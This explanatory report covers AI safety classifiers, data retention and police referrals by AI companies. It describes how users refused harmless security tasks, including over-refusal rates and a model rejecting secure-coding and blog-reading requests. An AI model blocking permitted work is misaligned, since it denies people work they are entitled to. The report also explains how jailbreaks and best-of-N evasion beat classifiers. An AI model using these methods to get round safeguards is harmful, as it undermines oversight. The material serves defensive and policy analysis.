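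The method starts with a written constitution, like the one behind Fable 5's biology classifier. For chemistry, the constitution permits explanations of school lessons and household products but restricts help with obtaining dangerous chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers across these categories. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known evasion methods to them, and another process generates new attacks. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text and trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the result.

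Because software generates the classifier's training examples, staff can respond to a new danger without collecting thousands of real ones. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting over-refusal, since the classifier also has to learn to recognize harmless chemistry.

#### The first generation

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One apparent success exposed a software error that let the chatbot continue briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer.

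On a sample of prompts from this exercise, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. Against this kind of attack, moderation helped far more than alignment training did.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of evasion attempts from 86% to under 5%, while increasing refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the same approach had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The participants had attacked the prototype, so their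 failure is weaker evidence about the practical version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

#### The 2026 successors

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the conversation. This made evasion harder but used 50% more compute. They offset the increase with a two-stage system, like the one OpenAI uses for biology and self-harm.

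In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity the chatbot already produces. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores were with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than combining two classifiers.

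The table counts high-risk flaws, meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
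| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is enormous. Anthropic puts the extra cost of the final system at about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4.

How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, so the probe's main advantage was that it needed little compute.

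The evidence on evasion is also less certain than the falling rates make it look. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average. If flaws turn up independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

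The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests companies' safeguards from outside, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, for some kinds of request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A realistic aim is to make evasion so slow and difficult that fewer people succeed and the company has time to notice attempts.

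### How much over-refusal is worth accepting?

Blocking more requests is the easiest way to make a filter harder to evade. Out of a million requests, the 2025 prototype would have refused about 440,000, the practical version about 3,800 more than the model alone, and the 2026 system about 500. How much to block depends on the danger, since more wrongful blocks can be justified for a weapons filter than for a profanity filter.

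In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to separate:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Professional tests that imitate an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
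| Benign | Secure coding and debugging | Allow |

The categories help separate objections to the policy from complaints about classification errors. When Fable 5 turns away a professional tester, the classifier is applying the policy correctly, so the tester's objection is to the policy itself. Other users ran into errors. At the June launch, SC Media reported a complaint from Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding as benign.

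Closing a gap can create more false positives, as it did when Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. The choice of model also matters. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* summarises research in which models trained with human feedback, when used as classifiers, tended to flag harmless text that resembled unsafe text.

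According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after the September update. Either a more accurate filter or a looser one could produce that drop. To show which it was, Anthropic would need to publish the filter's recall on the same set of attacks before and after the change.

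It would also help to know how much harm each successful evasion allows. Anthropic's draft 0-to-4 severity scale is based on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Under this scale, a method that got a model to reveal the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same result today would score zero because every scanner detects that flaw. Blocking thousands of harmless coding requests to prevent that result would make little sense, but blocking as many might be reasonable to stop a method that works across many kinds of attack. Even a very strict classifier can miss an attacker who spreads the work over many sessions, because catching them requires records of earlier conversations.

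## How much privacy does moderation cost?

The records a company needs to catch such an attacker will mostly be other people's harmless conversations. Even a single check reduces privacy somewhat, because software or a person has to read what the user wrote. But moderation can also protect privacy by keeping personal details out of prompts and answers, and by stopping people from using a model to steal other people's data.

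### Personal data as something to filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of personal data: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most guard models judge a message as a whole, but Privacy Filter labels each token as the beginning, middle or end of a personal detail, as a complete detail, or as not part of one. A company can then mask a phone number and leave the rest of the message unchanged.

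Someone still has to decide what counts as private. OpenAI's sample input is a work email with a first name, a product launch date and a 12-digit file number. A bank might want to mask all three, but a marketing team would find the email useless without the launch date. Masking also can't remove information that no single phrase reveals, such as a location that a model infers from a series of ordinary posts.

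Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters and uses only 50 million of them at a time. A company could probably run a model that small on its own computers and mask its text before sending anything to a chatbot provider. Used this way, the filter takes away almost no privacy, because nobody new reads the text. Checks for misuse take away more, because a provider can't simply trust a possible attacker to run them.

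### What each step exposes

| Step | Who or what reads or holds the text | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan | Software, for every message | A wrongful flag, or a lasting record that the account triggered one |
| Storage | The provider, a cloud company or the customer | Theft, a court order or a government request |
| Human review | The provider's or the customer's staff | A stranger reads something the user thought was private |
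| Report to police | Officers, and possibly prosecutors and a court | A police visit, an arrest or publicity |

The automatic scan is the least intrusive step, but it can leave a record. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, so it can know that an account triggered a flag without having the text that triggered it.

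Storage exposes the text to people who have nothing to do with moderation. In 2025, a court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company never had their data. Governments also ask for user data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives the totals for the following six months.

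| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts. These numbers are small for a service as large as ChatGPT, but each of the three kinds of request nearly doubled or more than doubled in six months.

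Human review is more intrusive than a scan, and companies limit it mainly by controlling access. OpenAI says that its reviewers work in secure systems, have limited access to user information, and must keep it confidential. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers see the business data it stores under its 2026 retention rule. It logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter the log. These controls discourage snooping, but they don't protect the privacy of a user whose conversation a reviewer opens for a legitimate reason and finds harmless.

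### The dispute over 30 days of storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for prompts and outputs on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for customers who had zero data retention. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. These include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of near-identical versions of a prompt until one succeeds.

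The best-of-N example is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the chances are independent. An attacker who sends 300 of them will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78

A filter that deletes each request immediately can't detect that an attacker's previous 299 requests were nearly identical. If it kept a record of them, it could stop the attacker after the first twenty.

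Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under this rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but it called the rule essential. Axios quotes the report in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

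OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's approach, though it agreed that checking single requests is not enough. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to let software look for such patterns without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text.

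On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the companies generally accepted the security argument for storing data, but many, especially in regulated industries, couldn't easily let Anthropic hold the data. Banks and law firms, for instance, work under rules about who may see certain information, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

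The table compares Anthropic's original rule with the two newer designs. Customers can switch on each of three options in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards separately (their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review), and the table shows that design with all three on.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
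| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can read | Flagged conversations | No conversations | No conversations, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| What the provider learns from a flag | The content, if a reviewer opens it | What the customer reports back | The type of activity and its severity |
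| Who reviews a flag | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's security team | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert |
| What remains | 30 days of text, and flagged text for longer | 30 days of text, held by the customer | Text held for monitoring, and the flagged images |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta | Tests announced in August, with no public sign of a launch since |

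Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened to eligible customers on 23 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it works through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's service to follow. When the software detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then looks up the conversations in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). Prompts and responses must still be kept for 30 days, but companies now have to store them on their own servers (Europa Press, 2026, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos*).

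OpenAI had planned to start rolling out its system and publish a technical white paper in September, but it does not seem to have done either.

Anthropic's temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with its original argument. Eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available to them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some customers have therefore used these models for months without the monitoring that Anthropic called essential in August. Anthropic probably allows this because it considers an established bank much less risky than an unknown customer. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the June rule was broader than the risk required.

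### What the new designs leave exposed

Both designs prevent the provider's employees from reading conversations, but software still has to read them. A program normally has to decrypt text before it can look for patterns in it, and neither company had explained how its system would do this by the time it announced its design. Someone who broke into that program, or secretly changed what it reports, might get the text without the customer's keys.

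It is also unclear who runs the program. A member of Anthropic's staff described it as automated systems "we provide to you", which sounds like software that the customer runs. But in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo, whose security chief praises the design, says that it keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company operates the detection. A customer may be comfortable with one of these arrangements and not another.

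Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some record of it. "Zero retention" therefore means that the provider keeps no text, but the text, or some representation of it, still exists elsewhere and can be stolen from there. Nobody has settled whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. Gogia considers the approach technically feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it.

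Both designs also give up some ability to catch misuse. If the flags go to the customer, a malicious customer ends up investigating itself. OpenAI partly avoids this by receiving the type and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Anthropic's design depends heavily on the customer reporting back honestly. The arrangement works best against threats the customer also wants to stop, such as a dishonest employee, a stolen password or an AI agent that breaks into a database without being told to.

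Attacks that involve several customers may also be harder to detect. Anthropic argued that detection requires comparing activity across accounts. If each company's records are stored separately under separate keys, an attacker who uses passwords stolen from five companies may look like five minor anomalies. The software could share warnings between customers without sharing text, but Anthropic hasn't said that it does.

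In early September, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company had published an independent audit or its specific criteria for labeling something unsafe. An auditor would need to test separately whether text can leak and whether the monitoring works. The first test requires access to the software and trying to extract text from it. The second requires planting simulated attacks spread over many sessions, then counting how many the monitoring detects and how many innocent customers it flags.

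None of this applies to most chatbot users. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero data retention never covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. The new designs would also be hard to extend to those plans, because they rely on the customer having a security team. An individual user has no such team, so a flag about a planned shooting would go to the person planning it.

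### When the company tells the police

The best-known failure to report involves the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI's moderation tools had flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence months earlier. Staff considered telling the authorities but decided not to, according to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats*. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports.

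Detection worked in this case, and human review worked at least to the extent that reviewers took the messages seriously enough to ban the account. But a ban doesn't protect anyone from a person who already has a plan, and it prevents the company from seeing what that person writes next. No one knows whether a report to the police would have prevented the shooting, since they might have found no grounds to act eight months in advance.

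The threshold for reporting seems to have been part of the problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes OpenAI's earlier rule, under which a reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. Someone who writes about violence months before an attack may not meet that test. In April 2026, OpenAI still required an imminent and credible risk, but said its criteria were flexible enough to cover users who don't mention a target, a method and a time.

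Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. The number excludes the reports that US law requires companies to make about child sexual abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 of those reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

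OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases to show that referrals help. In one, a farmer in Brazil was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The detention began around 20 June, before the third quarter, so the referral can't be one of the 200.

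Anthropic also reports users to the police. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the case, drawing on a police report that the newspaper obtained.

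About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next night wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human reviewer read them, and the company alerted local police. She now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. She said she had used Claude like a "diary", according to the sheriff quoted in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

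The two Anthropic cases look alike from outside, but only one ended in an arrest. The San Francisco case also involved a conflict of interest, because Anthropic was deciding how seriously to take a threat against its own staff. According to The American Prospect, the company told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process".

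#### How much to hand over

A company that reports someone has to choose how much of the conversation to share. In San Francisco, Anthropic told the police what the man had allegedly threatened but refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy. That kept the rest of his conversation private, but Common Dreams objects that without transcripts, the police couldn't judge for themselves how serious the threat was.

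The lawyer in the Brazilian case makes a related complaint that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A message can look very different depending on whether the chatbot had just proposed a crime story or asked about the farmer's son. Sharing as little as possible to protect a user's privacy can therefore hurt that user. It might be better to share the whole exchange around the threat, including the replies, and withhold unrelated conversations unless a court orders their release.

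### Duty to warn and private speech

The case for reporting resembles a duty some professionals already have. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. The moral argument applies fairly well to chatbots. If a company's staff have read a believable plan to kill people, and nobody else knows about it, keeping quiet is hard to defend. A mistaken police visit is frightening and sometimes dangerous, but usually less bad than a shooting.

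The comparison with a therapist is weaker for judging threats. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer at an AI company reads text from a stranger who may be joking, writing a novel or describing an unwanted thought. The company also scans far more conversations than any therapist hears, and because real plots are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag people who aren't planning anything.

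The main argument against reporting is that it may silence people who would benefit from talking. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might confide in a chatbot, which could calm them down and suggest professional help. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may write nothing, and then nobody can help them or warn anyone else. This effect is hard to measure because people who decide not to write leave no record.

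A company can reduce the effect by using milder measures first. OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents about signs of acute distress, sharing only what they need to support the child. In April it was preparing a similar option that would let adults name a trusted contact. Neither measure would be enough for someone who has a weapon and a target, but most worrying conversations don't involve either.

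Publishing a clear threshold would help too. A user who knew that the company reports only credible plans to hurt someone could discuss anger, revenge fantasies or crime fiction with less fear. OpenAI's flexible criteria make it harder for a careful attacker to avoid a report by leaving out the date, but also make it harder for an innocent user to predict what will be reported. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that reviewers read and dismiss.

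Those dismissed conversations may be the largest part of the privacy cost. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 flagged conversations in a quarter and reported 200 of them. For every report, they would have read 99 other conversations that led to none. If half of the 200 turned out to be jokes or fiction, 100 people would also have become known to the police for nothing. The real numbers could be much better or worse than these invented ones, and outsiders would need several figures to find out:

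| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Conversations that staff read for each referral | How much private text they read to find one apparent threat |
| Share of referrals that police judged unfounded | How often the company reports harmless people |
| Violent acts by users whom staff had reviewed but not reported | How often the threshold is too high |
| How often two reviewers reach the same decision | Whether the threshold means the same thing to everyone who applies it |
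| Time from the message to the report | Whether warnings arrive early enough to be useful |

The second and third figures need to appear together, because a company could improve either one by making the other worse. Companies would also need help from the police to produce them, and the police often don't tell a company what became of its report. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, but the company hasn't said which figures it will contain.
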